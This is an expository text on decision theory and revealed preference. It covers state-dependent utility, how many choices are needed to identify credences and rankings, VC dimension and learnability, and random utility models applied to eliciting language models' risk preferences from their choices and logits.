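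One possible explanation is that people who don't know the chances have no single credence function. According to *maxmin expected utility*, such a person judges each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of credence functions. When the test allowed for this, the pass rates among students stayed the same, and only one more person in the US sample passed.

The failures are also unlikely to be due to money being worth more in some states than in others, since a student has no obvious reason to value a dollar more when a chip is blue. Outside the laboratory, that explanation is often much more plausible.

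### When a dollar is worth more in one state

Record (d) makes sense for an agent that walks home in dry weather but needs $3.50 for the bus when it rains. Suppose it considers rain and dry weather equally likely. Each of its first 3.5 dollars in rain has a utility of 2, and every other dollar, in either state, has a utility of 1. At prices (2, 1), rain dollars cost twice as much but are worth twice as much up to the bus fare, so (3, 1) is as good as anything else it can afford. At prices (1, 1), it should buy at least $3.50 in rain and can divide the rest however it likes, so (4, 5) is also as good as anything else it can afford.

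This agent has *state-dependent utility*. It adds up credence times utility over the states, but uses a different utility function in each. Echenique and Saito give a weaker axiom for such agents. The axiom is the same as SARSEU except that both payments in each pair must come from the same state. A record satisfies this weaker axiom exactly when increasing, concave utility functions, one for each state, fit the record. Record (d) satisfies it because the second purchase pays more than the first in both states.

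Even state-dependent utility can't explain some purchases. Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). The second time, it had more to spend and dollars in the second state were relatively cheaper, but it stopped buying them. At (2, 2), one more dollar in the second state must have been worth twice as much to it as one more in the first. If its utilities are concave, then at (8, 0) another dollar in the second state was worth at least as much as before, and another in the first was worth no more. The agent should therefore have moved some money to the second state. Echenique and Saito show that an agent who considers both states equally likely but doesn't maximize expected utility could still make these purchases.

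Experimenters can therefore vary the budgets to find out which assumption failed. A record like (d) suggests that no single credence fits the choices if utility is the same in both states. The purchases of (2, 2) and (8, 0) are inconsistent with maximizing any sum of concave utilities over states.

### Why more choices of the same kind don't help

A record that passes SARSEU can also come from an agent with state-dependent utility. Suppose one agent has credences (1/2, 1/2) and utility *u* in both states. Another has credences (1/5, 4/5), but its utility is 2.5*u* in the first state and 0.625*u* in the second. For an act that yields x in the first state and y in the second, the other agent's expected utility is

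1/5 × 2.5*u*(x) + 4/5 × 0.625*u*(y) = 1/2 × *u*(x) + 1/2 × *u*(y).

That is the first agent's expected utility. The two agents assign the same expected utility to every act, so they make the same choices from any list. More purchases wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would the complete ordering in Savage's theorem.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a general method for changing an agent's credences and utilities without changing any option's expected utility. The method replaces the agent's credences with any others that are positive in the same states, and multiplies the utility in each of those states by the old credence divided by the new one.

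For example, record (e) seemed to show that the agent's credence in rain was between 2/3 and 4/5. But a credence of 1/4 fits the record just as well if money is worth nine times as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather. The range from 2/3 to 4/5 follows only if we assume that utility is state-independent.

Choices do reveal some kinds of state-dependence. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) mentions a walker who prefers carrying an umbrella if it rains and not carrying one if it is sunny. Simple choices about what to carry in each kind of weather would reveal this difference in preference.

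Their other example concerns life insurance. Someone's utility for money equals the amount if they live and its square root if they die. They can stake a prize on an event with probability 1/20 in which they live, or on one with probability 1/3 in which they die. With a prize of $100, the expected utilities are 5 and about 3.3, so they bet on the less likely event. With $25, the expected utilities are 1.25 and about 1.7, so they bet on the likelier one. If their utility were state-independent, the size of the prize wouldn't affect which event they bet on.

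No bet can reveal a constant factor that makes everything matter more in one state. New evidence can't reveal it either. Karni and Schmeidler note that two agents who differ only in this way will have different credences after they learn that some event has occurred, but will still make the same choices. An observer who only wants to predict the agent's bets can therefore ignore this factor, but it matters to anyone who wants to rely on the agent's credence as a forecast.

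### What counts as the same outcome

Assuming that utility is state-independent raises the question of which outcomes count as the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the credences an observer infers depend on the answer. Their example, which Baccelli also discusses, uses two currencies.

Suppose a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro next year, and an agent is indifferent between receiving $10 in the first state and receiving $10 in the second. If its utility is proportional to dollars, it considers the two states equally likely. If its utility is proportional to euros, it gets twice as much utility from the $10 in the first state (€10 rather than €5), so it must consider the second state twice as likely, with a credence of 2/3. The agent's choices are the same either way, and both descriptions satisfy Savage's conditions.

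The currency can determine whether a record passes SARSEU. Suppose the states in record (d) are these exchange rates instead of rain and dry weather. A euro in the second state is worth $2, so it costs twice as many tokens as a dollar in that state.

| | In dollars | In euros |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase | (3, 1) at prices (2, 1) | (3, 0.5) at prices (2, 2) |
| Implied credence in the first state | at least 2/3 | at least 1/2 |
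| Second purchase | (4, 5) at prices (1, 1) | (4, 2.5) at prices (1, 2) |
| Implied credence in the first state | at most 1/2 | at least 1/3 |

No credence fits the choices if the amounts are measured in dollars, but any credence of at least 1/2 and less than 1 fits if they are measured in euros. An observer who tested only the dollar amounts would conclude that the agent had no stable credence, when it may have been thinking in euros.

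Describing outcomes more carefully can help. The observer could list "enough money for the bus home when it rains" and the same sum on a dry day as separate outcomes. But Savage's theorem would then require an act that yields the first outcome on a dry day, which nobody can offer.

Before Savage, Frank Ramsey started from a neutral event, meaning one that the agent doesn't care about in itself. If the agent is also indifferent between the two sides of a bet on it, the agent's credence in the event should be 1/2. Baccelli objects that this indifference doesn't show that the event is neutral. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in the event would also be indifferent if it valued every prize twice as much when the event happened.

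### Richer kinds of choice

Ordinary bets assume that the agent can't affect which state occurs. The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that dropping this assumption could solve the problem, and Edi Karni later developed similar theories.

Suppose the first state is that the agent wins a match, and practice can improve its chances. One description of the agent gives it credences (1/2, 1/2) without practice and (4/5, 1/5) with practice, and the same utility *u* in both states. We can try to replace this with the earlier alternative, in which utility is 2.5*u* after a win and 0.625*u* after a loss. Without practice, the credences become (1/5, 4/5), as before. With practice, they would have to be 0.8/2.5 and 0.2/0.625 to give the same expected utilities. Both equal 0.32, so they sum to 0.64 and can't be credences.

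The only pair of factors that works is the one that leaves utility unchanged, because the credences must sum to 1 both with and without practice. That gives two equations for two unknown factors. Baccelli proves the general result, which requires as many linearly independent credence functions as there are states. The argument assumes that the agent loses no utility by practising and that a win is worth the same whether or not the agent practised for it. If the factors could differ with and without practice, the original problem would return.

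Baccelli also points out that the mathematics doesn't require the agent to influence the states. An agent that maximizes maxmin expected utility uses different credences to evaluate different acts, so the observer may be able to identify its whole set of credences in the same way. Expected utility, which many philosophers and economists regard as the standard of rationality, is therefore more vulnerable to the problem than its rivals. However, the sets of credences inferred using the rival theories may reflect caution as well as belief.

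The observer can also ask the agent to imagine different chances. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) used the preferences an agent would have if the states had specified probabilities. Schervish and colleagues proposed hypothetical acts in which a random device determines both the prize and the state. For example, the observer could ask whether the agent would rather receive a dollar in rain or in dry weather if a fair coin decided the weather. An agent with the same utility in both states would be indifferent. The agent with utilities 2.5*u* and 0.625*u* would choose the dollar in rain, because it is worth four times as much there.

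Once the observer knows that factor, ordinary bets reveal the credence. But no experimenter can make the weather depend on a coin, so the agent never has to act on its answer. An economist who accepts only real choices as evidence would reject this method. Robert Nau, quoted by Baccelli, takes the opposite view and argues that true probabilities are a primitive notion, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

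### State-independence as a convention

Karni describes the unique credences in theories like Savage's as "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent". This convention can be useful even if it isn't true, because observers who all adopt it will assign the same credences to an agent with given preferences, and those credences will predict the agent's bets correctly.

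Karni and Schmeidler propose a different convention for investment problems. The observer scales utility so that one more dollar at the agent's current wealth adds the same utility in every state, then uses the probabilities that go with that scale. A risk-averse agent then invests at least a little in a risky asset exactly when its expected return, calculated with these probabilities, is higher than a safe asset's. This rule could fail if the expected return were calculated with the agent's actual credences.

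For the agent that needs a bus fare, this convention gives rain a probability of 2/3. The agent's credence in rain is 1/2, but its first dollar is worth twice as much in rain as in dry weather. If someone gave the agent $5 to keep whether or not it rained, it could pay the fare, and the probability would fall to 1/2 even though the agent had learned nothing about the weather. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that their probabilities depend on wealth and don't necessarily represent belief.

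Treating state-independence as a convention therefore works well for describing choices, but it doesn't justify calling the result the agent's degree of belief. For that, the observer needs some reason to think the prize is worth the same to the agent in each state. This is easy to accept with coloured chips and small sums of money, but much harder if someone is betting on their own death or on the collapse of the currency the bet pays out in.

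### A language model betting on its own code

Suppose a language model has written a program, and a researcher wants to measure the model's credence that the program contains a bug. The researcher offers the team an hour of code review by an engineer, and asks the model to choose whether the team receives it if there is a bug or if there isn't. The model chooses the first option. But a review is worth little if the code is already correct, so a model that cares about the program might make the same choice even with a credence of only 1%.

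Replacing the engineer's hour with $100 for the team makes the problem less obvious but doesn't necessarily remove it. A bug might leave the team with repairs to pay for, making money worth 1.5 times as much to them. A model that took this into account and had a credence of 0.4 in a bug would be indifferent between the two bets, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1, but the researcher would infer a credence of 0.5. Offering the model many budgets wouldn't expose the mistake, because its purchases could still satisfy SARSEU.

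Following Schervish and colleagues, the researcher could ask the model to suppose that a fair coin had decided whether the program would contain a bug. If the model then considered $100 with a bug as good as $150 without one, and its utility was proportional to money over this range, the researcher could infer the factor of 1.5 and correct the credence to 0.4. This question is no less realistic than the others, which are also hypothetical. But the correction works only if the model accepts the stated chance and doesn't use its own opinion of the code instead. A simpler option would be to choose a prize unrelated to the program, such as a donation to a distant museum.

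## How many choices are needed

Even with a well-chosen prize, an observer needs at least 22 yes-or-no questions to be sure of identifying an agent's ranking of ten outcomes. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties. Each answer divides the remaining rankings into two groups, and the agent's ranking may always be in the larger one, so no question is certain to eliminate more than half. Twenty-one answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ rankings, or about 2.1 million, which is too few.

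For ten outcomes, 22 answers are also enough, because the Ford–Johnson algorithm sorts ten items in at most 22 comparisons. According to *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022), no method beats this algorithm for up to 11 items. But *Improved Average Complexity for Comparison-Based Sorting* (2017) notes that no method reaches the counting minimum for 12 to 15 items. For example, sorting 12 items takes 30 comparisons, while the counting minimum is 29.

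Halving works for credences too. The observer offers the agent a choice between a prize if it rains and a 50% chance of the same prize. If the agent prefers to bet on rain, its credence in rain is at least 1/2, and the observer next offers a 75% chance. Each answer halves the range of possible credences, so after seven choices the range is 1/128 wide, a little under one percentage point.

### Fixed and adaptive batteries

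Both methods are *adaptive*, meaning that each question depends on the earlier answers. A fixed list needs many more questions to guarantee the same result. Seven fixed questions can compare a credence with only seven chances, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into eight intervals. Dividing it into intervals of width 1/128 takes 127 fixed questions.

A fixed list of choices has to include every pair of options to guarantee a full ranking. If the list leaves out the choice between tea and coffee, and the agent ranks them next to each other, swapping them in the ranking would change none of the agent's answers.

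| Aim | Adaptive battery | Fixed battery |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 10 outcomes | 22 | 45 |
| Rank 50 outcomes | 215 to 219 | 1,225 |
| Locate a credence to within 1/128 | 7 | 127 |

However, the extra questions in a fixed battery can reveal inconsistency. An efficient sorting method skips any question whose answer transitivity already implies, so its record can't contain a cycle, and it would produce a ranking even for an agent that has no consistent ranking.

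Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a fixed set of questions, asking seven language models about every pair of 50 items in four wordings and both orders of presentation. That makes 9,800 questions for each set of items, before any repetition. The answers contained cycles, which a sorting method would have hidden. An observer who can ask fewer questions could sort the items first and then ask some of the skipped questions as a check.

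Adaptive batteries also take longer to run, because each question depends on the previous answer. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared an adaptive ranking method with counting how often each item won. With 8 to 256 comparisons, the two were almost equally accurate, and counting was faster because the comparisons could run in parallel. In the simulations in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026), adapting helped most when there were many options and few questions. The large savings in the table also assume that the agent never makes a mistake. In a halving search, one wrong early answer restricts all later questions to the wrong half of the range.

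### How much twenty answers can reveal

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If the questions are linear in a few unknowns, as they are when the utilities are known, most of those patterns are impossible.

With one unknown, each question cuts a line at a point, and 20 cuts make 21 intervals. With two unknowns, each question draws a straight line across a plane. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the first line adds one region, the second at most two, and the third at most three. Three lines make at most seven regions, and 20 lines make at most 211.

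With three unknowns, such as the credences in four states that sum to 1, the questions are planes. Twenty planes divide the space into at most

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 regions.

All the agents in one region give the same 20 answers, so the observer learns only which of at most 1,351 regions the agent is in. That is far fewer than the roughly one million possible patterns of answers. In principle, 11 perfectly chosen questions could distinguish as many regions. But at most about 0.13% of the possible patterns fit the theory, so an agent whose answers fit is very unlikely to have answered at random.

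Similar restrictions can make ranking much easier. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the observer can place the options on a map, and that the agent prefers whichever option is closer to some ideal point. If the map is a line, only 46 rankings of ten options are possible, so the observer needs at least 6 answers instead of 22. If it is a plane, there are 916 possible rankings and the minimum is 10.

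One method for ranking options placed on a map takes them in random order and asks about a pair only if the map and the earlier answers don't already settle which option ranks higher. The average number of questions grows in proportion to the map's number of dimensions times the logarithm of the number of options. Randomly chosen questions do much worse. With ten options on a plane, asking about a random 22 of the 45 pairs identifies the ranking at most 23% of the time.

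These savings depend on the map including everything the agent cares about. If it leaves something out, the method will fill in answers the agent would not have given. An observer can check for this by asking some of the questions the method skipped.

### Exact answers from a finite list

Halving never gives an exact credence, but Davidson and Suppes found conditions under which finitely many answers do. Their method has three steps, illustrated here with five prizes, A to E, ordered from worst to best.

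The observer first looks, as Ramsey did, for an event to which the agent assigns credence one half. A coin landing heads is such an event if the outcome doesn't affect how much the agent values each prize and, for any two prizes, the agent is indifferent between two bets. One bet gives the first prize on heads and the second on tails, and the other swaps them.

The second step uses the coin to compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", the credences cancel and *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C). The difference in utility between A and B therefore equals the difference between C and D. Three such indifferences show that all four differences are equal.

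| The agent is indifferent between | Equal steps in utility |
|---|---|
| A or D, and B or C | A to B, and C to D |
| B or E, and C or D | B to C, and D to E |
| A or E, and B or D | A to B, and D to E |

The observer can now assign the prizes utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the third step, these utilities reveal the agent's credence in other events. If the agent is indifferent between "E if it rains, A otherwise" and "B if it rains, C otherwise", then

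4*p* = *p* + 2(1 − *p*),

so its credence in rain is exactly 2/5.

Ranking five prizes takes up to 7 answers, checking the coin on every pair takes 10, comparing the steps takes 3, and the question about rain takes 1. These 21 answers can produce exact numbers if the observer already has suitable prizes and events and the agent can report indifference.

Davidson and Suppes prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy their twelve axioms, some credences and utilities represent those preferences. If there are at least five outcomes, the credences are unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

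Four outcomes aren't enough because Davidson and Suppes's method never offers a prize for certain, to avoid distortions from an agent that likes or dislikes gambling in itself. The direct way to check that B is halfway between A and C in utility is to compare a coin toss for A or C with B for certain. Without that comparison, four prizes with utilities of 0, 1, 5 and 6 produce the same indifferences between coin tosses as four with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

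### The price of exactness

The method requires prizes that are equally spaced in utility, and there is no reason to expect that any five prizes the observer happens to have will be. Using money makes this easier, since the observer can adjust the amounts until the steps are equal. But finding the right amounts requires a separate search, and the results are only as precise as that search. If E is worth 3.5 instead of 4, the agent whose credence in rain seemed to be 2/5 actually has a credence of 4/9, or about 0.44.

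The events have to be suitable too. Davidson and Suppes show that every credence their method can measure equals *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* and *n* are whole numbers smaller than the number of outcomes. Five outcomes allow only 13 values:

0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 1/2, 4/7, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1.

An event with a credence of 0.3 never makes the agent exactly indifferent in an informative way, so the axioms exclude it.

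These credences may not add like ordinary probabilities either. If two events can't both happen and have credences of 1/4 and 2/5, the credence that one of them happens should be 13/20, which isn't on the list. The method must then either leave the combined event out or assign it a credence that doesn't match the sum. The theorem does guarantee that the credences in an event and its opposite sum to 1, and that an event never has a lower credence than an event it includes.

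A more basic problem is that forced choices don't reveal indifference. Davidson and Suppes mention an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who counted a person as indifferent between two options if the person chose each half the time. Davidson and Suppes also mention a method of approximation from their own experiments, but think no finite list of axioms could characterize it.

If indifference can't be observed, the exact answers become ranges again. Suppose an agent chooses "E if it rains, A otherwise" over "B if it rains, C otherwise", but chooses "B if it rains, D otherwise" over "E if it rains, A otherwise". Its credence in rain is then between 2/5 and 1/2. One more choice can show whether the credence is above or below 3/7, but further choices between these prizes can't narrow the range, because 3/7 is the only value on the list between 2/5 and 1/2. Forced choices among five equally spaced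 prizes can place a credence in one of 12 intervals, the widest of which are 0 to 1/5 and 4/5 to 1.

### Batteries that a theory can always fit

The number of questions also matters for testing whether an agent maximizes expected utility at all. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) imagine a theorist trying to convince a sceptical journal editor. The theorist can't tamper with the subject's answers but chooses the questions, and may have picked ones whose answers could never contradict the theory.

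The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* (VC dimension) of a theory is the size of the largest battery for which the theory can fit every pattern of answers. Any longer battery has at least one pattern of answers that would refute the theory. With two unknowns, for example, two lines can divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two answers. Three lines make at most seven regions, but there are eight patterns of three answers, so the theory can't fit them all.

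Basu and Echenique calculate this dimension for three theories, assuming that the observer knows the agent's utilities. For expected utility, the dimension is at most the number of states, so 11 questions are enough to make refutation possible when there are ten states.

*Choquet expected utility* is more flexible. It gives each event a weight from 0 to 1, and an event can't have a smaller weight than one it includes, but the weights don't have to add up like probabilities. Economists developed it partly to describe people who avoid bets with unknown chances. With ten states, there are 252 events that contain exactly five states. None of these events includes another, so each can have any weight from 0 to 1, regardless of the others' weights. For each event, the observer can offer a bet that wins half a unit of utility if the event happens and loses half a unit otherwise. The agent accepts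 if the event's weight is at least 1/2, so the theory can fit any combination of answers to the 252 offers.

The third theory is maxmin expected utility, which allows the agent a set of credence functions. Its dimension is 2 when there are two states and infinite when there are three or more. In the latter case, Basu and Echenique construct batteries of any length in which, for every pattern of answers, some set of credence functions makes the agent accept exactly the acts accepted in that pattern.

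| Theory | VC dimension with 10 states | With 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Maxmin expected utility | infinite | infinite |

A test with only slightly more questions than the VC dimension can still be a very weak test of expected utility. With ten states and 11 questions, expected utility can fit up to 2,036 of the 2,048 possible answer patterns, so an agent choosing at random could pass more than 99% of the time. With ten states and 100 questions, it can fit fewer than one in 10¹⁷ patterns.

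These results also treat each refusal of the first option as a strict preference. If an agent must choose even when it is indifferent, a long series of choices can be as easy to pass as a short one. For example, an observer could ask about all 45 pairs of ten bets, each of which pays the same prize in a different one of ten states. Any set of answers would be consistent with a credence of 1/10 in every state, because an agent with those credences is indifferent between all the bets. Varying the prizes, or adding Savage's small bonus to one side, reduces this problem.

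### When the utilities are unknown

If the utilities are unknown, the theory can fit at least as many patterns of answers, so the VC dimension cannot decrease. With one event and a middle prize of known utility, any two questions about the agent's credence *p* in the event have at least one impossible pattern of answers. But if the middle prize's utility *m* is unknown, the observer can ask whether the agent prefers a bet on the event to the middle prize, and whether it prefers betting on the event to betting against it. All four patterns of answers are possible, because *p* can be above or below *m* whether or not it is above 1/2.

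If every question introduces two new prizes, no number of questions can refute the theory. Reusing prizes limits how many questions can be asked before some pattern of answers would refute it. Nau treats each product of a credence and a utility as a separate unknown, which makes every question linear. With ten states and ten outcomes, setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 leaves 90 unknowns. The VC dimension is therefore at most 90, so for any 91 questions, some pattern of answers would refute the theory. When the utilities are known, the VC dimension is at most 10.

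Stronger assumptions reduce the VC dimension. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) considers agents that value payments at T dates and discount later ones. If each date can have its own discount weight, the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If the weights must follow known polynomials in a single discount factor, the dimension is at most slightly more than the logarithm of the polynomials' degree, regardless of the number of dates. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes that the VC dimension is known for very few economic models.

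### What a finite VC dimension guarantees

The VC dimension also determines whether an observer can learn to predict an agent's choices. Suppose the observer draws questions at random and fits some member of the theory to the agent's answers. A theory is *learnable* if, with enough questions, the fitted member will very probably predict the answers to nearly all further questions drawn in the same way. Basu and Echenique use the standard machine-learning result that a theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Expected utility and Choquet expected utility are therefore learnable, but maxmin expected utility with three or more states isn't.

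The number of questions required is roughly proportional to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions the observer will tolerate and δ is the risk of exceeding it. With a VC dimension of 10 and both set at 5%, this gives about 260, which the observer would still have to multiply by a constant.

An observer can predict an agent's answers accurately and still misjudge its credences. If few of the questions involve rain, the observer could be badly wrong about the agent's credence in rain and still predict 95% of its answers. The guarantee of accurate prediction also applies only to questions from the same source as those the agent has already answered, so answers about small sums of money may not predict how the agent would choose when much more is at stake.

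### What happens as the record grows

Chambers and colleagues give conditions under which, after enough questions, any preference that fits the record will be close to the true one. The options in the questions must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually ask about every pair of those options. The preferences that the observer considers possible must all be locally strict and form a closed set.

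Local strictness rules out whole regions of indifference. An agent that doesn't care about amounts below a dollar violates it, because the agent is indifferent between 20 and 30 cents and between any amounts close to those two. If the observer allowed such preferences, some differences between agents might never show up in forced choices.

A set of preferences is *closed* if no sequence in it converges to a preference outside it. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, which we can treat as dollars, and the agent always prefers more money. Suppose the observer has not asked about any amount below one cent. Every answer then fits a utility function that starts at 1 for no money, falls to 0 at half a cent, and rises to 1 at a dollar. This function implies that the agent is indifferent between no money and a dollar. Questions about smaller amounts would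 rule it out, but another function with its lowest point closer to zero would still fit.

Each of these preferences is locally strict, but their limit is not. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) shows that preferences that fit ever longer records can even converge to total indifference, whatever the agent prefers. This can happen even if the complete infinite record would reveal the agent's preference perfectly.

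Assuming that more money is always better removes the problem in the dollar example. The conditions also hold for expected utility over lotteries with known chances, as long as the agent isn't indifferent to everything. When the conditions hold, all preferences that fit the growing record of choices converge to the same limit. That limit is the agent's own preference if the agent has one that meets the conditions.

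The numbers that represent a preference may fail to converge even if the preference does. If an observer divides the utilities by a larger number after each question, they shrink towards a constant, which wrongly suggests total indifference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert 2023) avoids this by setting the utility of the lowest sum of money to 0 and that of the highest to 1. It considers acts that yield a lottery over sums of money in each state. If the agent maximizes expected utility with the same utility function in every state, the estimates of both its credences and its utilities then converge to the right values.

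### Why convergence says little about a given battery

The fitted preference could be badly wrong for the first million questions and still converge, so convergence alone doesn't guarantee accuracy for a particular battery of questions. That guarantee requires a *rate*, which is a limit on the error for each number of questions.

For expected utility over lotteries, Chambers and colleagues bound the number of questions needed when the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there are three prizes, and the agent's chance of choosing the better option is always above 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. Then the number of questions that guarantees a given accuracy grows no faster than (1/error)^16, so halving the error could take 65,536 times as many questions. *Recovering Utility* also bounds the error for more general preferences over sums of money in several states. With ten states, halving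 that bound takes about a million times as many questions.

These are worst-case bounds for random questions, and well-chosen questions can do much better. If the agent makes no mistakes, each well-chosen question halves the error in estimating a single credence. The bounds also include constants that an observer may not know. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) derives guarantees for tests such as GARP, but the observer must know how sharply the agent's purchases can respond to a change in price. The paper describes its theorems as mainly existence results, because such quantities may be hard to determine in practice.

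If the answers contain no mistakes, an observer can avoid these difficulties by calculating the identified set from the record, without relying on theorems about the long run. After seven bets that each halve the range for the agent's credence, that range is 1/128 wide.

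## When the same question gets different answers

A halving search works only if the agent's answers never vary, but a language model's answers often do. The model writes by drawing each word or part of a word, called a *token*, at random from a weighted list, so it might choose tea the first time someone asks and coffee the second. Swapping the two options or rewording the question can also change its answer.

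Exact tests treat every answer as evidence of a preference, so a few stray answers can make a stable agent look incoherent. Suppose an agent has a fixed ranking of ten outcomes and picks the better of any two 95% of the time. If an observer asks about all 45 pairs once, the answers will contain no cycles only about 16% of the time. If the observer keeps repeating the questions, the agent will eventually give different answers about the same pair. Efficiency indices measure how serious such contradictions are, but they don't predict how often each answer should occur.

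### Choices with a random element

A *random utility model* does predict this. It assumes that the agent has a stable utility for each option, that a random disturbance raises or lowers each utility on each occasion, and that the agent takes the option with the highest total. An agent that likes tea more than coffee will usually choose tea, but it will occasionally choose coffee, when the disturbances favour coffee by more than the difference in utility.

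The most common version is the *logit* model. If *s* is the scale of the disturbances, the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))/*s*)).

| Utility gap, in units of *s* | Share of choices that go to the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

An agent that chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time therefore has a utility gap of about one noise unit between them. (The formula follows if the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.)

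Choice frequencies can reveal how strong a preference is, as well as its direction. Suppose the agent also chooses coffee over water 88% of the time. The step from water to coffee is then twice the step from coffee to tea. The model also predicts that the agent will choose tea over water 95% of the time, because tea is three units above water. The model is wrong if the agent chooses tea only 80% of the time.

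These conclusions assume that the noise has the same form and size in every comparison. Suppose the disturbances are half as large when the agent compares coffee with water. The 88% share then implies a gap of one original unit, so the two steps are equal. The 95% share for tea over water also fits if the noise in that comparison is two thirds of its original size. An observer who lets the noise vary freely from pair to pair can conclude only that the agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water.

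For agents that make mistakes, Chambers and colleagues infer the preference that conflicts with the fewest answers. They need no formula for the noise and assume only that the agent picks its preferred option more than half the time. Even this weak assumption can fail. An agent may be so drawn to the first option listed that it usually picks the worse option when that one comes first. Repeating the question in that order then only adds evidence for the wrong preference.

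### The unknown unit

Even if the noise is constant, choice frequencies reveal utility gaps only relative to the noise. Doubling every utility and doubling *s* leaves all probabilities unchanged. An agent that chooses tea 73% of the time may care a lot about drinks and answer carelessly, or care little and answer carefully. An observer therefore can't tell from frequencies alone which of two agents cares more about tea.

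With a language model, the researcher controls part of the noise. A model that chooses tea 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, although its preference for tea has not changed. At a temperature of zero it should always give the same answer, so repeating the question reveals nothing about the strength of that preference.

Frequencies don't separate credence from utility either. In the first example of a bet on rain, taking the bet had expected utility *pv* and declining had utility 1. If the agent takes the bet 27% of the time, then *pv* = 1 − *s*. This is more informative than a single refusal, which showed only that *pv* ≤ 1. But even if the observer knows that *s* is 0.2, a credence of 0.1 with *v* = 8 fits just as well as a credence of 0.8 with *v* = 1.

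### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Buchanan and Foster propose a more direct method for language models. Before producing a token, a model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is proportional to e^(logit/temperature). If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the odds between the two labels follow the logit formula exactly, with the logits in place of utilities and the temperature in place of *s*. Buchanan and Foster argue that researchers can therefore observe a model's utilities instead of estimating them from its choices.

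In June 2026, the researchers tested how twelve models chose between assets with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to choose immediately, without reasoning first. Seven were *open-weight* models, whose logits anyone can read. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the researchers relied mainly on repeated answers. They also asked each question with the assets swapped, and used the two results to remove any constant preference for a label.

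They then ran six checks, scoring each from 0 to 1.

| Check | What a perfect score means | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same asset are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours any asset with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
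| Transitivity | Preferences over three assets don't form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As an asset gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third asset doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

A reflexivity score of 0.1 on a question means that the model chose one label 95% of the time although both labels described the same asset. Nine of the twelve models averaged less than 0.1. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that this bias also affects choices between different assets, although they consider it harmless on the grounds that it affects only choices between identical ones. Among the open-weight models, position decided 14% of choices between a safer asset and one with a higher return, and 42% when the fitted utilities of the two assets were equal.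 It never decided the choice when one asset was both safer and higher in return.

An independence score of 0.5 on a question means that adding a worse asset changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Comparing these scores across models is misleading because they depend on the size of each model's logits. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, but one extra percentage point of return raised Gemma's logit about 38 times as much as Llama's. If we treat each average as the score on a typical question, the worse asset shifted Gemma's preference by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's by about 4.2. By this measure Llama's preferences were less stable, but it scored higher because they had so little effect on its answers.

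### Attitudes to risk

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The model is risk-averse if β is positive. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from about 0.003 for two versions of Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

One asset has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. According to the fitted utilities, the larger of the two Qwen models would choose the second, riskier asset 87% of the time and Ministral only 40%. But the estimates also depend on the wording. Ministral's β fell to 0.004 when the researchers presented the same assets in a compact format, and also when they used slightly different sentences. With either change, it would choose the riskier asset about 56% of the time. In the compact format, Llama 3.1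 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is almost neutral towards risk.

When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, the position bias grew in all four and also reversed direction in one. Estimates of β fell by almost half in two of the models and rose by about a quarter in the other two.

The method does work well when the true β is known. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 from the models' answers to questions they hadn't seen in training. Both copies also treated identical assets almost equally. A language model can therefore have a fairly stable utility function of this kind, at least for questions in a familiar format.

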